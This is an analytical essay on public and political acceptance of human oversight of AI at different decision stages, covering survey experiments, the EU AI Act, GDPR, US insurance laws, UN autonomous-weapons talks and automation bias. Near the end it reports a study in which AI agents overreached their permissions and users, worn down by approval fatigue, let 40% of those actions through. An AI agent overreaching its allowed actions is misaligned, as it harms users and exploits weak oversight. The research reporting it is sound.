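Some people say they would oppose AI no matter how much its results improved. A working paper by Friis and Riley, whose abstract appears in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), uses a large US survey covering 940 occupations to separate these objections in principle from objections to AI's performance. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies covering four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial.

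People can say this in a survey without giving anything up, and they may be less firm when they face an actual trade-off. In the drone experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, the group that would give up the pilot if an autonomous drone were modestly safer was larger than the group that would keep the pilot even if the drone were much safer. The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues can't show how many opponents would change their minds if the results were better, because its questions about principle deliberately left out expected performance and civilian harm.

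### Whether more control is better than some

Several experiments suggest that people want some control but gain little from having more. Dietvorst and colleagues found this with predictions of maths scores that people could adjust, and König and colleagues found something similar for public algorithms. An algorithm was about as popular when stakeholders were asked for their opinions as when their consent was required, and about as popular when the police or hospital could see how it worked as when independent experts tested it.

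*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) compared letting people influence how a prediction model was built with letting them decide how to use its predictions. Participants who influenced the model's design chose either the method it used to learn from data or the factors it took into account. Choosing the learning method made people more willing to rely on the model, but choosing the factors did not. Control over both the design and the use of predictions worked no better than control over one of them.

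Having both kinds of control helped less than it should have if people wanted as much control as possible. The experiment also suggests that control well before a decision can partly substitute for control over the result, at least for the person who has it. The difference between choosing the method and choosing the factors is harder to explain, but it shows that two forms of control at the same stage can have different effects. These findings need some caution because Cheng and Chouldechova only partly confirmed the earlier work on adjustable predictions when they repeated it.

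Control affected acceptance in an experiment that held accuracy equal. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, to predict the maths results of American high school students. They could choose help from a statistical model or another participant, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to submit the recommendation unchanged. This rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it.

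Better results can't explain the increase, because the adjustments made the predictions less accurate. People were also less likely to adjust recommendations with larger errors. But they got no feedback, so they may well have believed that they were improving the predictions, and they reported more confidence in them (48 out of 100, compared with 41). If they did believe this, it is hard to tell whether they wanted good results or control.

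How much each matters also seems to depend on the kind of decision. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments in which 841 participants chose between an algorithm and a human to make financial or romantic decisions for them. The experiments varied how much control participants would keep and how much they stood to gain. Both mattered, but their relative importance differed between contexts, and participants showed little sign of avoiding algorithms by default.

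In most of these experiments, participants had the control themselves, whereas a benefit claimant depends on an official she has never met. She might be happy with very little control of her own and still want the official to have a great deal, or she might care very little about someone else's control. The weak effect of human involvement in the UK permit experiment fits the second possibility better.

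### Review before a decision or on appeal

Two experiments on bank loans come closer to comparing two stages directly. In the conference poster *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: Ex-Post Human-in-the-Loop Appeal Process*, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023) asked people to imagine applying for a loan. They could choose a bank where a human reviews the initial decision before the applicant hears it, or one where a human reviews it only if the applicant appeals. In the first experiment, which had 295 participants, people preferred the earlier review.

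In the second study, with 974 people, some participants also read that a human review could change the decision in their favour but also against them, especially if it was already favourable. Xia and colleagues report that this explanation could lead people to prefer the appeal. Its effect depended on whether an algorithm or a human had made the initial decision, but this interaction explained only about 2% of the variation in answers.

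The explanation makes an appeal attractive because an automatic review can only hurt a woman whose loan the software has already approved, whereas with an appeal she alone decides whether to reopen the case. Part of her apparent preference about the stage was therefore a preference about her own chances, and it changed when she understood them better.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of the stage, because the banks also differ in how much human control they offer. Staff at one bank review every application, while staff at the other review only those that lead to an appeal. An applicant who prefers the earlier review might still be willing to borrow from the other bank.

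### A registered experiment on weapons and judges

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) is a registered experiment that could measure the value of human oversight much more precisely. Chan and Kurtis plan to randomly assign 1,500 US adults to four groups of 375. Two groups will read about autonomous weapons and two about AI judges. For each topic, one group will read about a fully autonomous AI and the other about an AI with a human who authorises each decision or can override it. The registry entry, from May 2026, contains no results.

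Participants first choose between the AI system and the present system of human decisions, with no stated difference in outcomes. They then say whether they would accept the AI if it performed 1% better, 5% better and so on up to 30%. Those who still refuse are asked about larger improvements, up to 100%. The improvement at which a participant accepts the AI is her switching point, and anyone who never accepts is a "never-switcher". Chan and Kurtis repeat this for three kinds of improvement: better performance, such as military success or public safety; better protection of civilians or more equal treatment; and lower cost.

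If the typical switching point for performance were 20% for fully autonomous weapons and 5% for weapons with human oversight, the public would be treating oversight as worth about 15 percentage points of better performance. If oversight hardly changed the switching points, people would seem to care mainly about results. A large group of people who never switched would be evidence of objections on principle, particularly if they refused improvements of every kind.

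The researchers will also test how much money participants will give up to back their answers. They have committed $100 to a group that campaigns against AI in the relevant field, such as Stop Killer Robots. Participants can raise or lower the donation, but doing so reduces the bonus they could earn from 75 cents to 50 cents or nothing. The researchers will carry out the choice of one randomly selected participant. The amounts participants give up are small, but most surveys don't require them to give up anything.

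Chan and Kurtis describe the design's first question as a choice at equal outcomes, but they define this as stating no differences. This is a weakness because, unless participants read that the outcomes are equal, some will assume that the AI makes more mistakes, as Americans did about the autonomous drone.

The experiment also can't show whether the stage matters, because it combines approval and interruption in one group. Putting them in separate groups would come closer to testing this, though they would probably still differ in how much control they seem to give.

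### The missing experiment

A proper test would keep the decision, the human intervention and the accuracy the same, and randomly vary the stage at which the intervention happens. The council's search for housing benefit fraud would suit this test well, because a human could intervene at any stage. Participants would all read that each year the software handles 10,000 claims and officials spend 1,000 hours on one task.

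| Stage | The officials' one task |
|---|---|
| Deployment | They test the software on old claims and can refuse to let the council use it |
| Selection | They choose which claims the software will investigate |
| Weighing | They set how sure the software must be of fraud before it stops the payments of each kind of household |
| Approval | They must confirm each decision before the payments stop |
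| Interruption | They watch while the software cuts payments in weekly steps, and can halt the cuts |
| Appeal | They reconsider a decision if the claimant objects, and can restore the payments |

A seventh group would read about the same software with no officials involved, to show how much human involvement at any stage adds to acceptance. Every group would read the same final result, such as 50 honest claimants a year permanently losing their benefit. This number should be the total after any corrections by officials, so that participants don't have to guess how many mistakes officials correct at each stage.

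The main question would be whether the participant accepts the council's use of the system. Researchers would then ask how many mistakes she thinks the system makes, to see whether she believed the figures. They would also ask how much control she thinks the officials have, since 1,000 hours of approving decisions may sound like more control than 1,000 hours of testing software. If people accepted approval more readily than testing even when they thought both gave officials equal control, that would be good evidence that the stage itself affects acceptance.

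The same experiment could test whether the amount of control or accuracy explains acceptance instead. Half the participants in each group with officials would read that the officials spend 3,000 hours instead of 1,000. Separately, half the participants in every group would read that 20 honest claimants lose their benefit instead of 50. The researchers could then compare the effect of moving the officials to a different stage with the effects of tripling their time and of preventing 30 mistakes.

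The experiment would need a large but manageable sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% acceptance, using the usual 5% significance threshold, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384 people,

where 7.84 is a standard figure for that threshold and that chance of success. Seven groups would take about 2,700 people, not many more than Horvath and colleagues recruited. Comparing every pair of stages would take more, because with 15 pairs among the six stages, one could easily show a difference by luck.

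Approval and appeal would differ in temporary harm even with the same number of permanent mistakes, because a claimant who wins an appeal may already have spent six weeks unable to pay her rent. Researchers could add a version in which the council keeps paying until the appeal is over. If that made appeals as acceptable as approval, people would mainly have been objecting to the six weeks without money. A clear remaining preference for approval would suggest that they want a human to look at the case before the council decides against anyone.

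## What laws and governments require at each stage

Laws on AI usually give a power or a duty to a particular person, such as a doctor who must decide before an insurer refuses to pay for treatment, or a supervisor who must be able to stop a machine. They rarely use the phrase "a human in the loop". The table sorts the main rules and proposals by the stage at which the person acts.

| Stage | Rule or proposal | Who acts, and how | Status |
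|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| Deployment | US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Senior officials review many weapons before development and fielding | President ordered an update in June 2026 |
| Selection and weighing | UN draft on autonomous weapons | Humans limit the targets, area and duration, and assess the legal duties | No binding force; talks continue until 2028 |
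| Approval | State laws on medical coverage | A clinician must decide before an insurer refuses care as unnecessary | In force in California since January 2025 |
| Interruption | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An overseer must be able to override or halt the system | Commission proposed a later start in November 2025 |
| Interruption | California bills on heavy autonomous trucks | A trained operator rides in the truck and can take over | Governor vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 |
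| Appeal | EU data protection law (GDPR) | A person affected can have a human intervene and can contest the decision | In force since 2018; Commission proposed changes in November 2025 |

### Keeping a system off the market

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly lets companies sell AI systems without asking a regulator first. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software for hiring or for welfare claims, the provider has to confirm that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses, the provider does this assessment itself. National authorities can later order a dangerous system off the market.

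The Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can evaluate a model and demand that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials can therefore control deployment, but mainly by having models withdrawn. This is less strict than the government test before use that 79% of Americans told the Program for Public Consultation they wanted.

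California requires robotaxi companies to get permits from two state agencies before they carry paying passengers in cars with no driver.

### The power to stop a system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar means. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

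The overseer must be able to do these things but generally doesn't have to decide each case. Suppose a bank's software handles 2,000 loan applications a day and one trained employee can override any decision. The bank would have to show that this oversight was adequate for the risks, but not that the employee had read every application.

The kind of human involvement Article 14 requires has the weakest support in the experiments. In the studies by Yurrita and colleagues, a process seemed fairer when a civil servant decided every case, but not when an employee checked only uncertain cases. If those results hold more widely, Article 14 may do little for public acceptance, even if it prevents some harm.

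The EU AI Act requires human approval for one use, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a railway station. At least two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses.

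Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. Under the proposal, the rules for uses such as hiring and welfare would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

In 2023, California's legislature passed AB 316, a bill that would have required a trained safety operator inside every autonomous vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) to watch the road and take over when necessary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that existing law gave regulators enough authority, and vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024. A later bill, AB 33, would require a safety operator in autonomous vehicles that deliver goods to homes or businesses. In April 2025, the state's motor vehicle department proposed letting companies test heavy trucks in stages, first with a safety driver and later without one.

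The bills and the department's plan place permanent human control at different stages. The bills would require someone in the cab who could always interrupt the truck, while the department's plan would let officials decide when a company no longer needed such a person. Batur and Pendyala's finding that three in four US adults wanted to be able to take manual control seems to favour the bills, though they asked about respondents themselves taking control of self-driving cars. A driver beside a 30-tonne truck may care a great deal whether someone is in its cab, or may only want it to brake well.

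### Clinicians who must decide before a refusal

US health insurers often decide in advance whether a treatment is medically necessary, and many use software to help. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars the software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that judgment. The software must also use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just group data.

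Texas passed a law in 2025 that forbids insurers' reviewers to use an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. It doesn't forbid automatic approval. If an insurer received 1,000 requests for treatment and its software would approve 850 of them, the insurer could let the software approve those 850, but a human would have to decide on the other 150.

An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 adds a condition about how the human decides. The insurer's medical director must review each proposed denial individually, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The law addresses the problem of doctors signing whatever the software proposes, although a regulator may find it hard to prove what a doctor relied on.

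These laws fit public preferences better than Article 14 does because they require a human decision, not just the ability to intervene, before a patient goes without treatment. Waldman and Martin's company surveys also support the focus on refusals, since the chance to appeal clearly improved the legitimacy of bad outcomes but not of good ones. People may well feel the same about a check beforehand. The match is still indirect, because most patients in the studies of medical AI were thinking about their own doctor, whereas an insurer's doctor works for the organisation that saves money when she says no.

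### Review of automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision, such as the refusal of a loan, that is made solely by automated means and has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

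Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could try to avoid it by having an employee confirm each of the software's refusals and saying that a human had decided. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Adding a human at the last step therefore does not always avoid Article 22 when an earlier step has effectively determined the outcome.

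The Commission's November 2025 proposals would make Article 22 more permissive. They would rewrite the right as a list of conditions under which a company may automate a decision. They would also clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. A bank could then more easily justify automating loan decisions that loan officers could make.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The Act shifts some human involvement from making decisions to reviewing them afterwards.

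There is some evidence that the British public would accept that exchange. In the permit experiment by Horvath and colleagues, UK residents heavily penalised systems that had no appeal, but cared little how much of the original decision humans made. The experiment had an administrator process every application, though, so it can't show how people would react if no official were involved until they complained.

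### Meaningful human control and appropriate human judgement

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Debate about human involvement in weapons uses its own terms, and the two main ones suggest different stages for human intervention.

The British disarmament group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013 to describe what autonomous weapons might lack. States have never agreed on a definition. Drawing on the research literature, Jungherr and colleagues say that a person with a formal role in the loop has meaningful control only if they understand the system's behaviour, monitor it as it runs, can correct its mistakes, and are accountable for the outcome.

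US policy instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders can exercise that judgment before launch, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. The commander who sent a drone over a valley for two hours with no radio link arguably exercised appropriate judgment, but she lacked meaningful control in the demanding sense because she could not watch or stop the drone.

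Part of the disagreement is about what human control adds. US diplomats have long argued that what matters is whether a weapon carries out its commander's intentions. A soldier who fires an unguided shell can't call it back, and a guided missile that corrects its own course may carry out the commander's intentions better. Supporters of meaningful human control reply that intentions formed hours earlier can't cover circumstances nobody foresaw.

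States' positions also depend on their interests. A state that relies on automatic missile defences doesn't want a rule that requires a human to approve each interception in the three seconds available. A state without such weapons loses little by accepting the rule and may be safer if its neighbours accept it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in protecting the laws of war, used the more demanding phrase in the title of its appeal to states during the November 2026 conference, *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

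Negotiators tried to combine two ideas in the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes a debate over what the phrase meant. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that allowed neither human judgement nor human control.

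### What the UN draft would require

The *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), defined an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still met this definition if a human had set the parameters for its targets. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

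| Stage | What states would have to do or should do under the December 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Deployment | Review each weapon's legality, test it in realistic simulations, and limit its area, its duration and the number of attacks it can make alone |
| Selection | Limit the types of target and restrict use to "military objects" |
| Weighing | Have a human assess the legal obligations that apply to the weapon's effects |
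| Approval | No explicit duty to approve each target |
| Interruption | Ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, and/or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself |
| After the attack | Investigate possible violations and hold individuals accountable |

Most of these requirements concern control at deployment. The commander in the valley would meet many of them, and because the draft says "and/or", she might not need a radio link if the drone disabled itself after two hours. The draft also bars the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters after launch without human involvement, including by learning as it operates.

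Read literally, the restriction to "military objects" would rule out weapons that seek out people, including enemy soldiers. But the usual term in the laws of war is "military *objectives*", which include combatants, so a state could argue that the draft's wording means the same thing.

The draft would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, but it says only that states "should" take the measures for ensuring human judgement and control. An army that ignored one of these measures could say that it had achieved the required control in some other way.

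This falls short of having a pilot choose the target, which most Americans in the drone experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka preferred when the risks were equal. Most chose the autonomous drone when it was safer, so the conflict with their views is less clear in that case.

### The 2026 negotiations

Negotiators kept changing the draft until September 2026. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day and removed a provision for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. The December draft contained nothing so explicit, so either negotiators had added the provision since then or the Post was describing the broader clause on human legal assessment.

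The two delegations also removed requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable, along with a reference to ethical considerations. The final text no longer included references to explainability and traceability, which would help investigators find out why a weapon struck a school and who was responsible. It still treated human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law.

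According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told a later meeting that the group had adopted this report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regretted that the text didn't reflect all the progress made but considered it a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

States had to decide on those negotiations at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the week. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a negotiating mandate.

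*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a critical account of how the text changed. A clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, supporters had offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

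The UN arms conference produced a two-year mandate to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end of the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law governs the technology. Most participating governments thought that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

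The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while campaigners saw it as another delay. Both views have some basis. States have now agreed to draft an instrument, whereas their previous mandate was to "consider and formulate" elements of one (United Nations, 2025). But they have not agreed to make it binding, and Russia or the United States can still prevent them from doing so in 2028. For now, no treaty specifically requires that a human approve an autonomous weapon's target or be able to stop its attack. People who use such weapons must still follow the general laws of war, including the duty to cancel a strike that would cause excessive civilian harm.

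### US policy on autonomous weapons

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, by 3 September. IANS reported that the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September. The 2023 directive's requirement for appropriate human judgment remains until the Pentagon replaces that directive. Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions over starting again in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

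The memorandum suggests what the update may emphasise. It calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". This definition describes interruption, or withdrawal after something has gone wrong. The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping AI use within the law. It does not require a human to approve a strike or choose a target, though the directive could still do so.

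The memorandum relies on the military to supervise itself, and critics doubt this is enough. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The Pentagon may also lack the staff to supervise itself. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

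### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. It accepted some military uses and did not object to autonomous weapons in principle.

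The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its officials said they did not intend to use AI for either of the things Anthropic feared. They objected to a private company having a veto over military operations, which they thought should be subject to the law and to elected leaders. They also worried that a supplier might withdraw a tool soldiers relied on. When Anthropic held to its limits, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

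The June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The introduction to *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) describes the termination rule as largely a response to this dispute.

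Anthropic's limit on weapons applied only when no human was involved in selecting and attacking the target. It left room for software that proposes targets to officers. According to IANS, the Washington Post reported that one of Anthropic's chatbots helped the US military find almost 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. That is one target about every

86,400 seconds / 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds.

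Many officers could have worked at once, so they may have spent much longer than 86 seconds on each target. But at that pace, much could depend on the quality of the human review, which Anthropic's limit did not specify.

Public opinion partly supports each side. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, Americans were more comfortable with AI that identifies targets for air strikes than with a system that destroys enemy units by itself. Anthropic set its limit in roughly the same place. The survey did not ask whether a company should enforce that limit. The experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg suggests that people slightly prefer governments to technology companies as the authority over AI. Someone could therefore want Anthropic's limit but think Congress should impose it.

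### What politicians and officials accept

Political acceptance is the willingness of legislators, officials and governments to permit a use of AI or accept a rule about it. It can differ greatly from public acceptance because politicians also respond to industries, unions, rival states and one another.

The US government opposes a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but the American public isn't unusually permissive about them. In the nine-country survey, Americans rated the fully autonomous lethal system lower than Italians, Spaniards or the French did. Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. The US's military position and its rivalry with China and Russia seem much more likely than public opinion to explain the government's opposition.

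Some citizens may reason as their governments do. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive of military AI, but these people were slightly more supportive (a standardised coefficient of 0.13). One explanation the researchers offer is that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous also expect other countries to use it, and don't want their own to go without. The survey can't confirm this, but if it is right, warnings about the dangers of military AI could increase support for it unless people also believe that other countries will accept limits.

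California's state senate passed the 2023 truck bill by 36 votes to 2, which is far more agreement than polls find among the public on driverless vehicles. The governor, who belonged to the same party as most of those senators, then vetoed it. Senators may have supported the bill because it would also have protected truck drivers' jobs and the Teamsters union campaigned for it, so the vote is weak evidence that they cared about the stage at which a human can intervene.

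Surveys of officials avoid some of these pressures. In *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (2021), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 690 local officials in the United States, who make many of the decisions about local AI use. The officials supported autonomous vehicles more than autonomous surgery, and those who had used ride-hailing apps were more favourable to the vehicles. Officials who said they were familiar with AI also approved of more uses of it. As with the public, both the task and familiarity matter. The results concern whether to allow a technology, so they do not show at which stage officials would want a human involved.

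An experiment with legislators could show this more directly. Researchers could ask state legislators to vote on a bill about insurance software, randomly varying whether a clinician must approve each refusal or review it on appeal. Both versions would state the same cost and number of wrong refusals. Researchers could also tell half of the legislators that most of their constituents preferred having a clinician approve each refusal. If this information changed votes much more than the stage of review did, it would suggest legislators care about human involvement mainly because voters do.

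## Whether public acceptance should decide where humans intervene

Suppose most people in a country want an officer to approve every strike by an armed drone. It may seem obvious that the law should then require one, but the step from opinion to law depends on several premises:

1. The public prefers to have a human at a certain stage, such as approval.
2. This preference is informed and stable.
3. A human at that stage can exercise control.
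4. Policy should follow preferences of this kind.
5. So the law should require a human at that stage.

There is good evidence that people want a human involved, but weaker evidence about the stage at which they want it. Even someone who is sure that the public wants an officer to approve strikes can reject a law requiring this, because people might change their minds after learning more, the officer might approve whatever the software proposes, or popularity might be a poor basis for the rule.

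### Whether the preference is informed and stable

In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter used a YouGov survey to ask 1,000 Americans how they felt about weapons that make their own lethal targeting decisions. She reported in Duck of Minerva that 55% opposed such weapons, 26% favoured them and 18% were not sure. A campaign to ban them had just begun, and 53% supported it. When asked to explain their answers, many who were unsure leaned towards caution, while supporters most often said the weapons would protect US troops. Opposition was strongest among the highly educated, the well informed and the military. This suggests the opposition didn't come from ignorance, though a sample of 1,000 can't have included many serving soldiers.

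Michael Horowitz then tested how firm this opposition was, in an experiment published in 2016. Among people who read no background information, 48% opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them, according to Carpenter's summary in Duck of Minerva. But support reached 61% in his most favourable scenario, in which the weapons protected US soldiers and outperformed the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say the weapons offend the public conscience, a standard in the law of war.

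Carpenter objected that leading questions can produce almost any answer. Horowitz had described only the weapons' possible advantages, and had never asked people to imagine them malfunctioning or killing civilians. She also thought he had measured the wrong thing, because conscience concerns what people think is right and his scenarios invited them to think about what would be useful. She compared his scenarios to the story of a ticking bomb, which raises support for torture even though most Americans opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency.

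Horowitz replied that he had tested whether context changes opinions and had not claimed to measure the public conscience. Few people have thought much about autonomous weapons, so those asked about them without context may give a first reaction rather than a settled view. In a real debate, politicians and campaigners will supply the context. He had left out unfavourable scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed. In a longer version of the reply, also in Duck of Minerva, he added that weighing costs and benefits can itself be a moral judgment, for instance when the benefit is fewer civilian deaths.

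Carpenter's survey is the better evidence of what people think before a debate, but Horowitz's experiment better tests whether they would still think it afterwards. A law that has to last for decades needs a preference that survives debate, so his result is a problem for the argument. However, it shows only that favorable information about the weapons can win people over, not what they would think after hearing both sides.

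Poll answers can be unreliable whether or not the question states a technology's purpose. In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, a paper on autonomous weapons, Millar and Moon ask readers to imagine a poll on whether the government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People who want to stop terrorism could say yes without knowing what a phased cyclotron is. A question that mentions no purpose avoids this problem but may lead people to picture robots from films. One of Carpenter's unsure respondents mentioned the Terminator.

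When people know little about a weapon, they probably rely on broader attitudes. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, each extra point of belief that AI benefits society was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of willingness to use military force with 0.17 points more. If people judge weapons partly by how they feel about AI in general, a few years of good or bad experiences with chatbots could change what they want from the military.

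Overall opposition to autonomous weapons has at least not collapsed over time. Human Wrongs Watch (2021) reported an Ipsos poll of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in which 62% opposed them and 21% supported them. Because this poll surveyed different people from Carpenter's, it can't show whether individuals keep the same opinion.

In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) theorize that the stability of people's opinions depends on whether they hold them as moral convictions, and on whether they care about what the weapon is or what it does. Their earlier draft (2020) named four types of people, who seem to fit these two distinctions as follows. The statements are invented examples.

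| | Cares about what the weapon is | Cares about what the weapon does |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | Moral instinct: "A machine should never kill a person" | Moral outcome: "We must use whatever kills the fewest civilians" |
| No moral conviction | Technology sceptic: "I don't like relying on machines" | Operational outcome: "Use it if it wins battles" |

Their two national surveys found that moral conviction was common, but that opponents had different reasons and some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. A conviction can therefore be stable without supporting a human at any particular stage. A woman committed to protecting civilians will want a pilot while she thinks pilots make fewer mistakes, and an autonomous drone once she thinks drones make fewer. The drone experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka suggests that many people would switch in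 this way. A law that followed her lasting value would require whichever weapon was safer. Only people who object to the machine itself have a stable preference for the human.

### Whether the human would be in control

Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no warning, as when an officer doesn't check a building for children because the software didn't flag it as a school. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a vehicle labeled "military truck" even though it has rows of passenger windows. Better software can make the problem worse, because the rarer its mistakes are, the more likely reviewers are to stop looking closely.

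Technology companies have met the same problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer and ask permission for some steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people grow so used to these requests that they agree without reading them. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve an agent's actions one by one allowed 40% of the requests in which it overreached (96 of 238). They stopped the other 60%, so their approval gave some protection, but much less than "a human approves every action" suggests.

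Soldiers might do better than ordinary users. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether each was friendly or hostile. In most tasks, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. They also read that the adviser had either been tested extensively or was still being tested.

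The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier tasks, where participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the easier tasks with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%. These figures include tasks in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers after advice from a well-tested adviser and 4.6% after advice from one still in testing, while the public treated the two almost alike.

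This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training works. Cadets got 77% of the practice questions right. The public got 52%, which is barely better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But the groups took the test three years apart, and the study had no untrained cadets for comparison. Everyone also gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer who reviews a list of targets sees the software's answer first.

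Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier tasks and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that people were more likely to dismiss good advice than to follow bad advice. These percentages probably exaggerate the distrust. Each cadet did five easier tasks, and four of the nine versions of a task involved AI advice, so cadets should have received AI advice in about

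236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 tasks.

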